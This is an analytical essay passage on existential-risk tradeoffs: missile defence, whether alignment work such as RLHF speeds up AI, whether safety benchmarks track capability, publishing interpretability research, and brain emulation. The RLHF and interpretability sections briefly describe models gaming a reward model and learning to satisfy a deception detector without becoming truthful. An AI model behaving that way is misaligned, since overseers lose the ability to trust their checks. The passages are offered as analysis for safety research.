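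Missile defence looks worse when judged by its effect on existential risk than by how many lives it would save on average. It works best against small attacks, which humanity would survive, but its side effects increase the danger of a large war, which humanity might not survive. Small attacks still matter because they could escalate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a small or accidental attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, that one in ten such attacks would grow into a full-scale nuclear war, and that a shield would stop 80 percent of the attacks. The shield would then lower the yearly chance of a full-scale war by 0.008 percentage points. If the chance of such a war starting in other ways is 0.2 percent a year, the shield increases the total risk if it raises that chance above 0.208 percent. Nobody can estimate the effect on rivals that precisely, so it is hard to justify confidence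 that a shield raises or lowers the risk on net.

### Golden Dome

President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against missile attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which include Russia and China. The project, now called Golden Dome, has more modest first aims. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that it would give priority to attacks by rogue nations and surprise attacks on American leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, will depend on new technology.

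The most controversial part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which could hit missiles soon after launch. No such fleet exists yet (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

Guetlein puts the programme's cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures describe different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its design. Even the system the CBO costed might not stop a major attack by Russia or China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

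The CBO attributes about 70 percent of Golden Dome's acquisition costs of just over $1 trillion to the interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO's version has 7,800 of them but could engage only ten targets at once, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. That is more than $70 billion for each missile the layer could engage at the same time. Other layers would get further chances to stop missiles, but an enemy could overwhelm this one by launching more missiles together, at a tiny fraction of that price. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, said in 1985 that a shield should be cheaper to extend than to overcome, and the orbital layer seems to fail that test by a wide margin.

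It is unclear how much of Golden Dome the United States will build. For 2027 the Pentagon requested about $400 million in ordinary funding and $17.1 billion through a special budget bill, but the Senate majority leader thinks that bill is unlikely to pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that senators writing the defence budget want to add $9.4 billion to the ordinary funding instead and require an independent cost estimate. The programme's deputy director says work is continuing with money Congress has already provided.

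Silos and submarines take years to build, so Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare in the 2020s for what the Golden Dome missile shield might be able to do in 2035. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, which makes it easier for Russia to respond with more warheads. If Russia and China expand their arsenals and Congress then stops paying for Golden Dome, the United States would face the extra warheads without the shield.

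## Alignment research that also makes AI more capable

Research that makes an AI system safer often makes it more capable too, whereas a lock on a nuclear weapon does not make the explosion any bigger. Alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and a system that does what people want is also a better product. The research may therefore lead to more dangerous systems being built sooner, even as it makes each one safer. The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers helped to develop and companies later used to build chatbots.

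### How RLHF works

It is hard to write down exactly what makes an answer good, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. In RLHF, an AI produces two or more outputs for the same task and a person picks the best. Developers then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every output a score, and the developers adjust it until the scores fit the choices according to a formula such as

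P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent, and if A leads by two points, the chance is about 88 percent. In the last step, the AI attempts many new tasks, the reward model scores the results in place of a person, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the AI may otherwise find strange outputs that score well but people would dislike.

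Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and nobody had to define a good backflip. OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model almost certainly contained less knowledge, but RLHF had made its existing abilities much easier to use by training it to follow instructions. GPT-3 had only been trained to continue a text, so it might respond to a question with more questions.

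### Would it have come anyway?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI until 2020 and defended that work in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Christiano argued that researchers need to try simple methods before they can study where those methods fail. RLHF teaches an AI to produce outputs that look good to people, but some of those outputs aren't good. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, are meant to fix this while still learning from human judgments. Christiano wanted RLHF working so that people could start on these proposals.

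He also thought the work had done little to speed up AI. He said that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. Holding it back would have left models more capable than they seemed, which might have made later progress more sudden. His "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

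Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI research. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot trained only on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect.

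The evidence on whether companies needed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a sellable chatbot is mixed. OpenAI had two similar models, one trained on good examples and the other with RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, though their training data may also have differed in other ways. In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took this as a sign that companies couldn't make a sellable chatbot without RLHF, but his inference relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF had behaved better.

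Christiano and Habryka assumed different baselines. Christiano assumed that somebody would have developed RLHF or a cruder substitute as soon as it was profitable, and that the public would have discovered how good language models are by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Habryka assumed that companies would have taken much longer to make chatbots controllable enough to sell. He pointed out that Anthropic was the only other company with its own RLHF system ready, and he discounted it because former OpenAI staff had founded it.

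Habryka also complained that people who worked on RLHF used to say both that it would hardly speed up AI and that nobody else would do the work. The second claim, if true, would make them responsible for RLHF's commercial effects too. Another commenter argued that if RLHF would have been developed anyway, the early work made no difference. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters".

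On Christiano's baseline, the benefit is whatever safety researchers gained from having RLHF a few years early. He conceded that this may have been less than he had hoped. Most of the follow-up work went poorly with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with stronger models. Methods such as debate turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could perhaps have worked on something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

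Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about timing than the tone of their exchange suggests. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to 16. In the earlier invented example, each year of hastening adds 0.21 percentage points of existential risk. At that rate, four weeks would add about 0.016 points and 16 weeks about 0.065, even if RLHF was entirely responsible for ChatGPT. If the step risk from AI is 10 percent, RLHF would offset the larger increase by removing less than a hundredth of that risk.

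Habryka also thought that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the laboratories that had been leading until then, and that their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. If so, ChatGPT made the transition itself more dangerous. That harm can't be measured in weeks, and it could be many times larger than the harm from the lost time. So it seems more useful to ask how much RLHF contributed to the race than exactly how many weeks it saved.

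### Measuring the spillover

Christiano and Habryka were guessing at the effects of work done years earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, suggest that safety researchers measure their work's effects on capability as they go. If two methods make a model equally safe but one also increases its general capability, they call that increase a "capabilities externality". Greater capability can help or harm safety, so the overall effect of that method is less clear. They recommend testing every method on both a safety measure and ordinary tasks, and preferring methods that improve safety relative to capability.

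"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" gives training on human preferences as an example of a method that predictably makes models more capable, because "users prefer smarter models". Work on truthfulness can also do this. A model can become more truthful by knowing more, which is clearly a gain in capability, or by being more honest or better at judging how sure it should be. The paper advises safety researchers to work on honesty and on that judgment of confidence.

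One objection is that some safety problems appear only in more capable systems, so safety researchers have to build those systems to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that other people will build them anyway, and that safety researchers have plenty of neglected problems to study until then. Christiano's experience with debate gives some support to their reply, but their reply holds only if safety researchers can get access to the new systems soon enough to use what they learn.

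Their test would catch only part of what Habryka was worried about. A method that made chatbots polite enough to sell but left their scores on ordinary tasks unchanged would pass, even if it attracted billions of dollars for building larger models. A strict rule against spillovers could also rule out useful work. Suppose, with invented figures, that one method lowers existential risk by 0.3 percentage points and adds 0.1 points by speeding up AI, while another lowers it by 0.05 points and speeds up nothing. The second has the better ratio of safety to capability, but the first lowers risk four times as much on net.

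### Do safety tests measure safety?

The method also needs a safety measure that isn't actually a measure of capability. Two years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-authored, checked whether common safety measures meet this requirement. The title refers to presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

Researchers first gave 26 chatbots 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the results on a common scale. Each model's capability score was the weighted combination of its results that best separated the models, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. For each safety test, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that test and their ranking by capability. This correlation is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.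 The average correlation between capability tests was about 0.68, and the researchers counted anything below 0.4 as low.

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether people like the answers | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Knowing how sure to be | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
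| Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse. Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. A company could improve its scores on these tests just by training a larger model, and then advertise that model as safer.

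Small choices of method could change the answer completely. The Brier score, another common measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the calibration error in the table had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model gets more questions right. Differences in Brier score between models come mostly from the second term.

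These correlations show whether more capable models score better on a safety test. They don't measure spillover, which is whether safety work makes models more capable. TruthfulQA has a high correlation, but somebody might still find a way to improve a model's score on it without making the model better at anything else. A high correlation does suggest that the problem will shrink as models improve, even if safety researchers ignore it. Ren and colleagues recommend working instead on problems that will remain or get worse. This is an argument about the baseline, and it holds only if the test measures the problem people care about.

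A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, as the researchers point out. A test that assigned random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

### What later studies found

More recent work supports the warning about safety tests but makes individual correlations look less reliable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of other AI systems' actions show anything unsafe. Its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, depended on how they scored the answers. It was 0.71 when they averaged a model's success on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe ones. The correlation for safe records alone had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, and it fell as they added more.

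They also thought for a while that two kinds of safety traded off against each other. Across seven models, the two had a correlation of −0.64, and models that were better at recognising harmless records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, so their larger correlations are unlikely to be flukes of this kind, but it would be unwise to rely on their exact figures or assume that they still hold for newer models.

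Safety tests also disagree with each other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models and found that tests of the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues say this version is often the only bias test that companies report for new models. Ren and colleagues had already warned that companies were using a version of BBQ whose scores tracked capability.

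Combining only the tests that don't correlate with capability doesn't solve the problem. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses nine of the tests from Ren and colleagues and finds that many of them correlate only weakly with each other. The exceptions are the three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), which do correlate with each other.

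*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents tend to behave dangerously, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. So at least some dangerous tendencies don't go away as models get smarter, and work on them is worth more than one might conclude from the high correlations found elsewhere.

Safety is not a single quantity that can be compared with capability. A researcher can show that a method makes a model harder to jailbreak without improving its reasoning, but not that it makes the model safer in general. Judging the method's effect on existential risk also requires deciding how much jailbreaks matter to that risk, which cannot be determined from a correlation.

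### When safety research speeds up capability

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how a laboratory should divide its computing power if safety research might also advance capability. The model, a companion to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes a laboratory that initially uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI on the way. Gan took the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as a forecast.

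At any moment, the risk per month is

(state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × exp(−safety knowledge)

In this model, state risk depends on how capable AI already is, step risk applies to each further gain in capability, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power used for capability research, so doubling that power speeds up progress by only about 41 percent. In the version with spillover, each unit of computing power used for safety research also counts as 0.2 units used for capability research.

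In the model, a regulator must choose a fixed division of computing power before knowing how safety research works, and can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount. The model includes 13 ways safety research might work, three of them with spillover. If customers will be able to use all the computing power freed when capability research is finished, the regulator's best choice is to raise the safety share to 14.5 percent, taking the whole increase from customers.

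| Division of computing power | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Full speed, with 5% for safety | 75.0% |
| 14.5% for safety, no spillover | 58.1% |
| 14.5% for safety, with spillover | 58.7% |
| Best division if the regulator knows about the spillover | 53.2% |

The policy removes about 17 percentage points of risk, and spillover from safety research into capability research adds only about 0.6. The extra safety research speeds up capability research by less than 2 percent, which, under the model's formula, brings the end forward by about six days. Even if a unit of safety research advanced capability as much as a unit of capability research does, the end would come less than a month sooner.

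The last row of the table shows a larger effect. With spillover, better models reach customers sooner, so customers lose less from the policy than the regulator expected. Had the regulator known this, it could have put more computing power into safety for the same loss of service and lowered the risk by another 5.4 points. In the worst of the 13 cases, not knowing about the spillover leaves the risk 5.9 points higher, or 4.9 if customers can't use the freed computing power. Without spillover, not knowing how safety research works leaves the risk at most 0.28 points higher, whatever the limit on lost service. This regulator therefore gains more from learning whether safety research speeds up capability than from learning whether it is unproductive.

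This doesn't show that spillovers are harmless, let alone good. The regulator can turn the time and services saved into extra safety, while an unregulated laboratory might just finish sooner. The figure of 0.2 is also an assumption, and the real one would be difficult to measure because laboratories can't easily separate the two kinds of research. Gan cites an estimate by Anthropic, based on rough labels covering a single week, that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety.

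In the model, spillover also depends on how much computing power safety research uses. RLHF needed little computing power but had a large effect because every company could copy the idea. The model has only one laboratory, so it leaves out this kind of spillover.

### Publishing interpretability research

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. A developer who can see how a model reaches its answers may be able to catch it deceiving people. The main concern in the debate over this research is that others may copy its findings to build better networks. For example, the 2023 paper "Hyena Hierarchy", which proposed an alternative to the standard design for language models, drew on interpretability research into how those models recall patterns from earlier in a text.

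Supporters of publishing want every company to be able to check its own models, and outsiders to be able to check the methods. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged other companies to invest more in interpretability because he feared that AI would become extremely powerful before anyone understood it. A method that only its inventors can use does little to reduce that danger, because another company may build the next dangerous model.

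Recent results have made it harder to separate understanding models from improving them. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published a way to find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery or making things up, and to use those patterns during training to keep the model from acquiring the traits. In early 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire used signals from inside a model as training rewards so that it would make up fewer facts, which would make it both safer and a better product.

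Using interpretability in training creates another problem, which a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* described in 2023. If developers reward a model whenever a detector that reads its internal activity judges it to be truthful, the model may become more truthful, or it may only learn to satisfy the detector. A second model trained to give the same answers without this reward would score lower on the detector, despite being just as truthful. So developers who train against a published detector may improve their product but lose a way of catching deception.

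Nobody has good measurements of how much interpretability research speeds up AI. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established tests. Until such tests exist, it makes sense to decide case by case whether to publish. A method for detecting deception mainly helps people who want to check a model, so the case for publishing it is strong, even though someone might misuse it in training. A finding that shows how to train the same model with half the computing power would speed up every developer, even if it came from interpretability research. Keeping it private would delay its spread only until another laboratory discovered it, which may be soon, but the delay would do very little harm if the finding has no use in safety.

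## Whole brain emulation: a safer route to powerful minds, or a detour through danger

Instead of aligning a machine, researchers could copy a mind that already has goals people would approve of. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does, so an emulation of a kind and careful person should be kind and careful too. Nobody has made one, and researchers would first have to learn a great deal about how brains produce intelligence. Other people could use that knowledge to build powerful AI without human values.

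### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. This matters for safety because a copy of a trustworthy person is useful only if it stays trustworthy in situations nobody has tested.

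Making an emulation starts with a scan. Researchers usually preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

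A connectome leaves out much of what a model needs, such as the exact strength of each connection. To fill in the rest, researchers record the activity of living neurons, but they have never recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. The closest they have come is about 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons.

Researchers also need to know how neurons change. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats this as the critical uncertainty. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals over milliseconds. They know much less about how connections grow stronger or weaker over hours and days, which is how people learn. High-resolution imaging destroys the tissue, so researchers can't use it to watch a connection change. An emulation without these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't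 form lasting memories. Zanichelli and colleagues' standard for a minimal brain emulation doesn't require learning, so a model could meet it and still be unable to do a week's work.

Finally, a human emulation needs a very large computer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10 billion billion calculations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because of the memory needed, and running them would cost about $40,000 an hour. Large AI companies already have enough chips, but they lack the data to run an emulation.

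### How far the work has got

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 500,000 times as many.

Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), "We have not uploaded flies." He explains that in many of these demonstrations, software trained on top of the connectome produces most of the behavior. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had learned one song and couldn't play others.

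Earlier in 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks later, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also control a virtual fly's body. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a model works the way the animal does.

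There has also been progress. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of a fly's brain that reproduced some simple behaviours, even though it gave every neuron the same properties and took the strength of each connection from the connectome. In October 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* reported behaviour linking a fly's senses to its movements without training. Mineault had called that a research-grade problem a month earlier.

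Mammal brains are much harder to map. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 of the mouse's 70 million neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the map by hand another $7–21 billion, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Better software has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in brain mapping. If they are right, progress in AI brings emulation nearer but also makes it less likely to come first.

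Computers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes one with 86 billion neurons, running on 18,432 computing nodes. But the model isn't a copy of any person's brain, because its wiring comes from a type of scan that shows bundles of nerve fibres rather than individual connections, and its connections can't change through learning.

Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of about a 50 percent chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. Few people who worry about AI expect powerful AI to take that long to arrive.

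### Why people want it

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers emulation before AI desirable but unrealistic. With a human emulation, people would know roughly what kind of mind they were getting. Emulations could work on alignment. They could also do jobs that companies would otherwise give to AI, which would make it easier to ban dangerous AI. More ambitiously, people might carefully improve an emulation until it became a superintelligence that still had human values.

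Much of this depends on many emulations, or very fast ones. In principle, developers could copy a trusted researcher a thousand times and run every copy at high speed. But the memo estimates that the first emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed. An hour of an emulated person's work would then cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Later emulations could be cheaper if developers found shortcuts, though a shortcut might change the person.

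In an early online discussion, Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, said that his colleagues and those at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed it would probably be better to have emulations before AI. He thought further analysis might change this judgment. Even if the judgment was right, he did not think it followed that speeding up emulation was the best way to reduce existential risk. The neuroscience needed for emulation might make powerful AI possible first. Work on safe AI might also be more urgent, if it takes longer than building the institutions to manage emulations.

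### Two transitions instead of one

Emulation would probably not remove the need to deal with AI. Someone would eventually build AI that outperforms emulations, so humanity would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI. Each is a step risk. If the first has risk e and the second has risk a, the total is

1 − (1 − e) × (1 − a)

Suppose, with invented figures, that going straight to AI has a 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe and the arrival of emulations has a 10 percent risk.

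| Path | Risk from emulation | Risk from AI afterwards | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to AI | none | 20% | 20% |
| Emulation first, and it helps a lot with AI | 10% | 8% | 17.2% |
| Emulation first, and it helps less | 10% | 12% | 20.8% |

Emulation lowers total risk in the second row but raises it in the third, even though it removes 40 percent of the risk from AI there. To break even, the risk from AI has to fall to about 11.1 percent, because 0.9 × 0.889 is 0.8. If emulation had only a 5 percent risk, the risk from AI would only have to fall to 15.8 percent. If emulations could permanently stop anyone from building dangerous AI, the total would be just the risk from emulation.

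The time between the transitions also adds risk. If developing emulations first delayed AI by ten years, and the state risk was 0.1 percent a year, the total in the second row would rise from 17.2 to about 18 percent. That is still lower than the risk of going straight to AI, but by a smaller margin.

It is hard to say whether emulations could nearly halve the risk from AI. According to the memo, 1 percent of the world's AI chips in 2027 could run about 50 emulations, which at five times human speed would do as much work as 250 people. The emulations might be exceptionally good researchers, but ordinary people could do the same work for far less money. A larger share of the chips would help, though governments might have to take them from AI companies.

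All of this assumes emulation comes first. The memo predicts AI that matches people across the board within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even with such AI to help, making the first human emulation would take about another year, or six months if nearly everything worked the first time. By then the world would have faced much or all of the 20 percent risk, and emulation would come too late to reduce that part.

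### What could go wrong with a finished emulation

The 10 percent in the example stands for several dangers. The emulation might not be a good enough copy, and the memo's author worries that the result might be someone effectively drunk or insane. Drugs, lack of sleep and small genetic differences can all change how people think and feel, so a small error in how the model learns could gradually change its personality. Testers could check its memories in an afternoon, but not how it would behave after a year. The person being scanned would also have to die, because the only known way to scan a brain in enough detail destroys it.

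A perfect copy could be dangerous too. Most people have never been able to copy themselves or rewrite parts of their own minds, so a person's good behaviour in ordinary life is limited evidence of how their emulation would use those powers. The people who controlled the computers could also make thousands of copies of a loyal follower. If a government did that, it might no longer need its citizens' cooperation and could perhaps stay in power permanently.

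*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its impact more gradual. If the price of computing halved every two years (an illustrative rate), an emulation that cost $40,000 an hour today would cost $1,250 an hour in ten years and $39 in 20. If researchers solved the last scientific problem in emulation today, governments would have years to adapt while emulations became cheaper. If they solved it in 20 years, companies could replace much of their workforce almost at once.

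Early emulations would be less disruptive because they would be few and expensive, but that would also limit how much they could help make AI safe. Waiting for cheaper computers would make emulations more useful but their arrival more dangerous.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start, making it harder for the first person copied to dominate everyone else. They consider this conclusion weaker than the one about timing.

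Much also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation will be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but more likely to destabilise international politics if computing power is easy to steal. A thief could run many copies of himself on other people's machines, or force a stolen copy of somebody else to work for him. At first, the size of an emulation would offer some protection. Copying two petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 18 days, and the thief would then need thousands of chips to run the copy. These obstacles might stop a criminal gang, but probably not a large state.

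Whether researchers should publish their work on emulation depends partly on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think open research would make emulation safer if computers can be made secure, but may be more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open methods and open-source software because they see some reason to expect that good security is possible. But their argument is about the dangers of emulations. Even with perfect security, open publication would give AI developers every useful discovery from emulation research.

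### What a half-finished emulation is good for

Critics of emulation research think the main danger is the discoveries made along the way. In their view, solving the whole problem would be very good, but solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of it would mostly help people build brain-inspired AI. If they are right, a project would add risk for nearly all of its life and reduce risk only at the end, if it succeeded.

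The first argument for this is that some parts of the brain are easier to copy than others. The cortex, which does much of the learning and reasoning, has a fairly uniform structure, so a good model of one piece might apply to much of the rest. Other regions contain hundreds of specialised circuits that researchers would have to study separately. Neurons' fast responses are also easier to model than their slow changes. Researchers might therefore be able to reproduce much of human intelligence well before human kindness.

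Researchers will also be tempted to fill the gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. If they don't know how a certain type of neuron changes overnight, they can train an artificial substitute until the whole model performs well. This is likely to make the model more capable without making it more human. It might resemble a particular person for half a minute and then gradually stop resembling them. The worm network is a simple example, because training enabled it to control a fly's body convincingly even though it was modelled on a different animal's brain.

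Supporters reply that a sensible project would begin with emulations of flies and mice, which are not dangerous. A mouse emulation running on its own is probably safe, but critics worry that someone else could take its model of the cortex, make it many times larger and train it for other purposes. Secrecy might prevent this, but a project of this size would need many specialists over many years, and they would talk, publish or change jobs.

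Another reply is that AI companies are making rapid progress without copying brains, so a few ideas from neuroscience would hardly matter. The critics answer that emulations could rescue humanity from AI only if human brains can do something important that AI can't, and in that case a partial emulation might give AI the missing ability. This answer is more convincing against plans in which emulations outthink AI than against plans that rely on people already knowing and trusting the person emulated, since that trust wouldn't make anyone else's AI more capable.

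The danger of attempting emulation depends on how likely the project is to succeed. In the invented example, emulation that succeeds and helps a lot lowers the total risk by 2.8 points, from 20 to 17.2 percent. Suppose a failed attempt raises the risk from AI to 20.5 percent because it leaves useful discoveries behind. The attempt then reduces risk on net only if its chance of success is above about 15 percent. If failure adds just 0.05 points, a 2 percent chance is enough. So the critics' objection holds only if the project is unlikely to succeed and the discoveries it leaves behind are important.

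Byrnes accepts much of this argument. He expects that people trying to emulate a brain would understand how it learns well enough to build brain-like AI, and that somebody would build it before the emulation was ready. A large collection of complete scans might shorten the gap between the two, since work on emulation could start as soon as anyone understood how to use the scans. But he lists several reasons emulation might still take years longer, including the possibility that memories depend on chemistry the scans don't show.

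### What would 100 million dollars change?

According to the memo, the amounts of money now under discussion probably wouldn't make much difference either way. Neuroscience accounts for perhaps 3 percent of progress in AI, and $100 million is about 7 percent of a year's worldwide spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 percent of a year, so the estimated harm from spending $100 million is that powerful AI would arrive about 0.8 days sooner, with low and high estimates of 0.2 and 4 days.

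The 3 percent comes partly from a list of major advances in AI, few of which owed much to the study of brains. The critics reply that neuroscientists haven't yet understood the brain well enough to offer AI developers much, and that a project that came close to emulating a person would offer far more. The calculation also treats emulation research as average neuroscience, although it aims at the knowledge most useful for building a mind. If it were ten times as useful to AI developers as average neuroscience (an invented figure), the same money would bring AI forward by eight days.

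The estimate of the benefit assumes that emulations would matter only if governments paused AI development, because otherwise AI would outperform them. The money helps if it makes emulations ready just before such a pause collapses. Let h be the chance per month that the pause collapses, T the number of months needed to make emulations, and Δ the number of months the money saves. The chance that those saved months make the difference is roughly

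h × Δ × exp(−hT)

The exponential is the chance that the pause lasts until emulations are nearly ready, and hΔ is the chance that it collapses during the time saved. The result is highest when h is 1/T. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, this maximum is about 0.9 percent, which the author reduces to 0.3 percent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

| Step in the estimate | Value |
| --- | --- |
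| Chance that the time saved makes the difference | 0.3% |
| Chance that emulations are useful and the world agrees on a pause | 1% |
| Reduction in existential risk if they are ready in time | 10 percentage points |
| Expected reduction from $100 million | 0.0003 percentage points |

The memo gives the harm in days and the benefit in percentage points, so they can't be compared directly. The table below makes a rough comparison using the invented rate from the earlier example, 0.21 percentage points of existential risk for each year AI is hastened. It assumes that AI is hastened in proportion to spending. The benefits are the memo author's estimates.

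| Spending | Risk removed, in percentage points | Risk added by hastening AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |
| $100 million | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| $1 billion | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

On these figures, a small grant reduces risk and a large one adds to it, because the time saved grows much more slowly than the spending. The figures are too rough to settle the question, and the author did much of the arithmetic with the AI model Claude. But they show that of two tiny effects, one can lower risk while the other raises it, and that a verdict on a small grant may not apply to a large programme.

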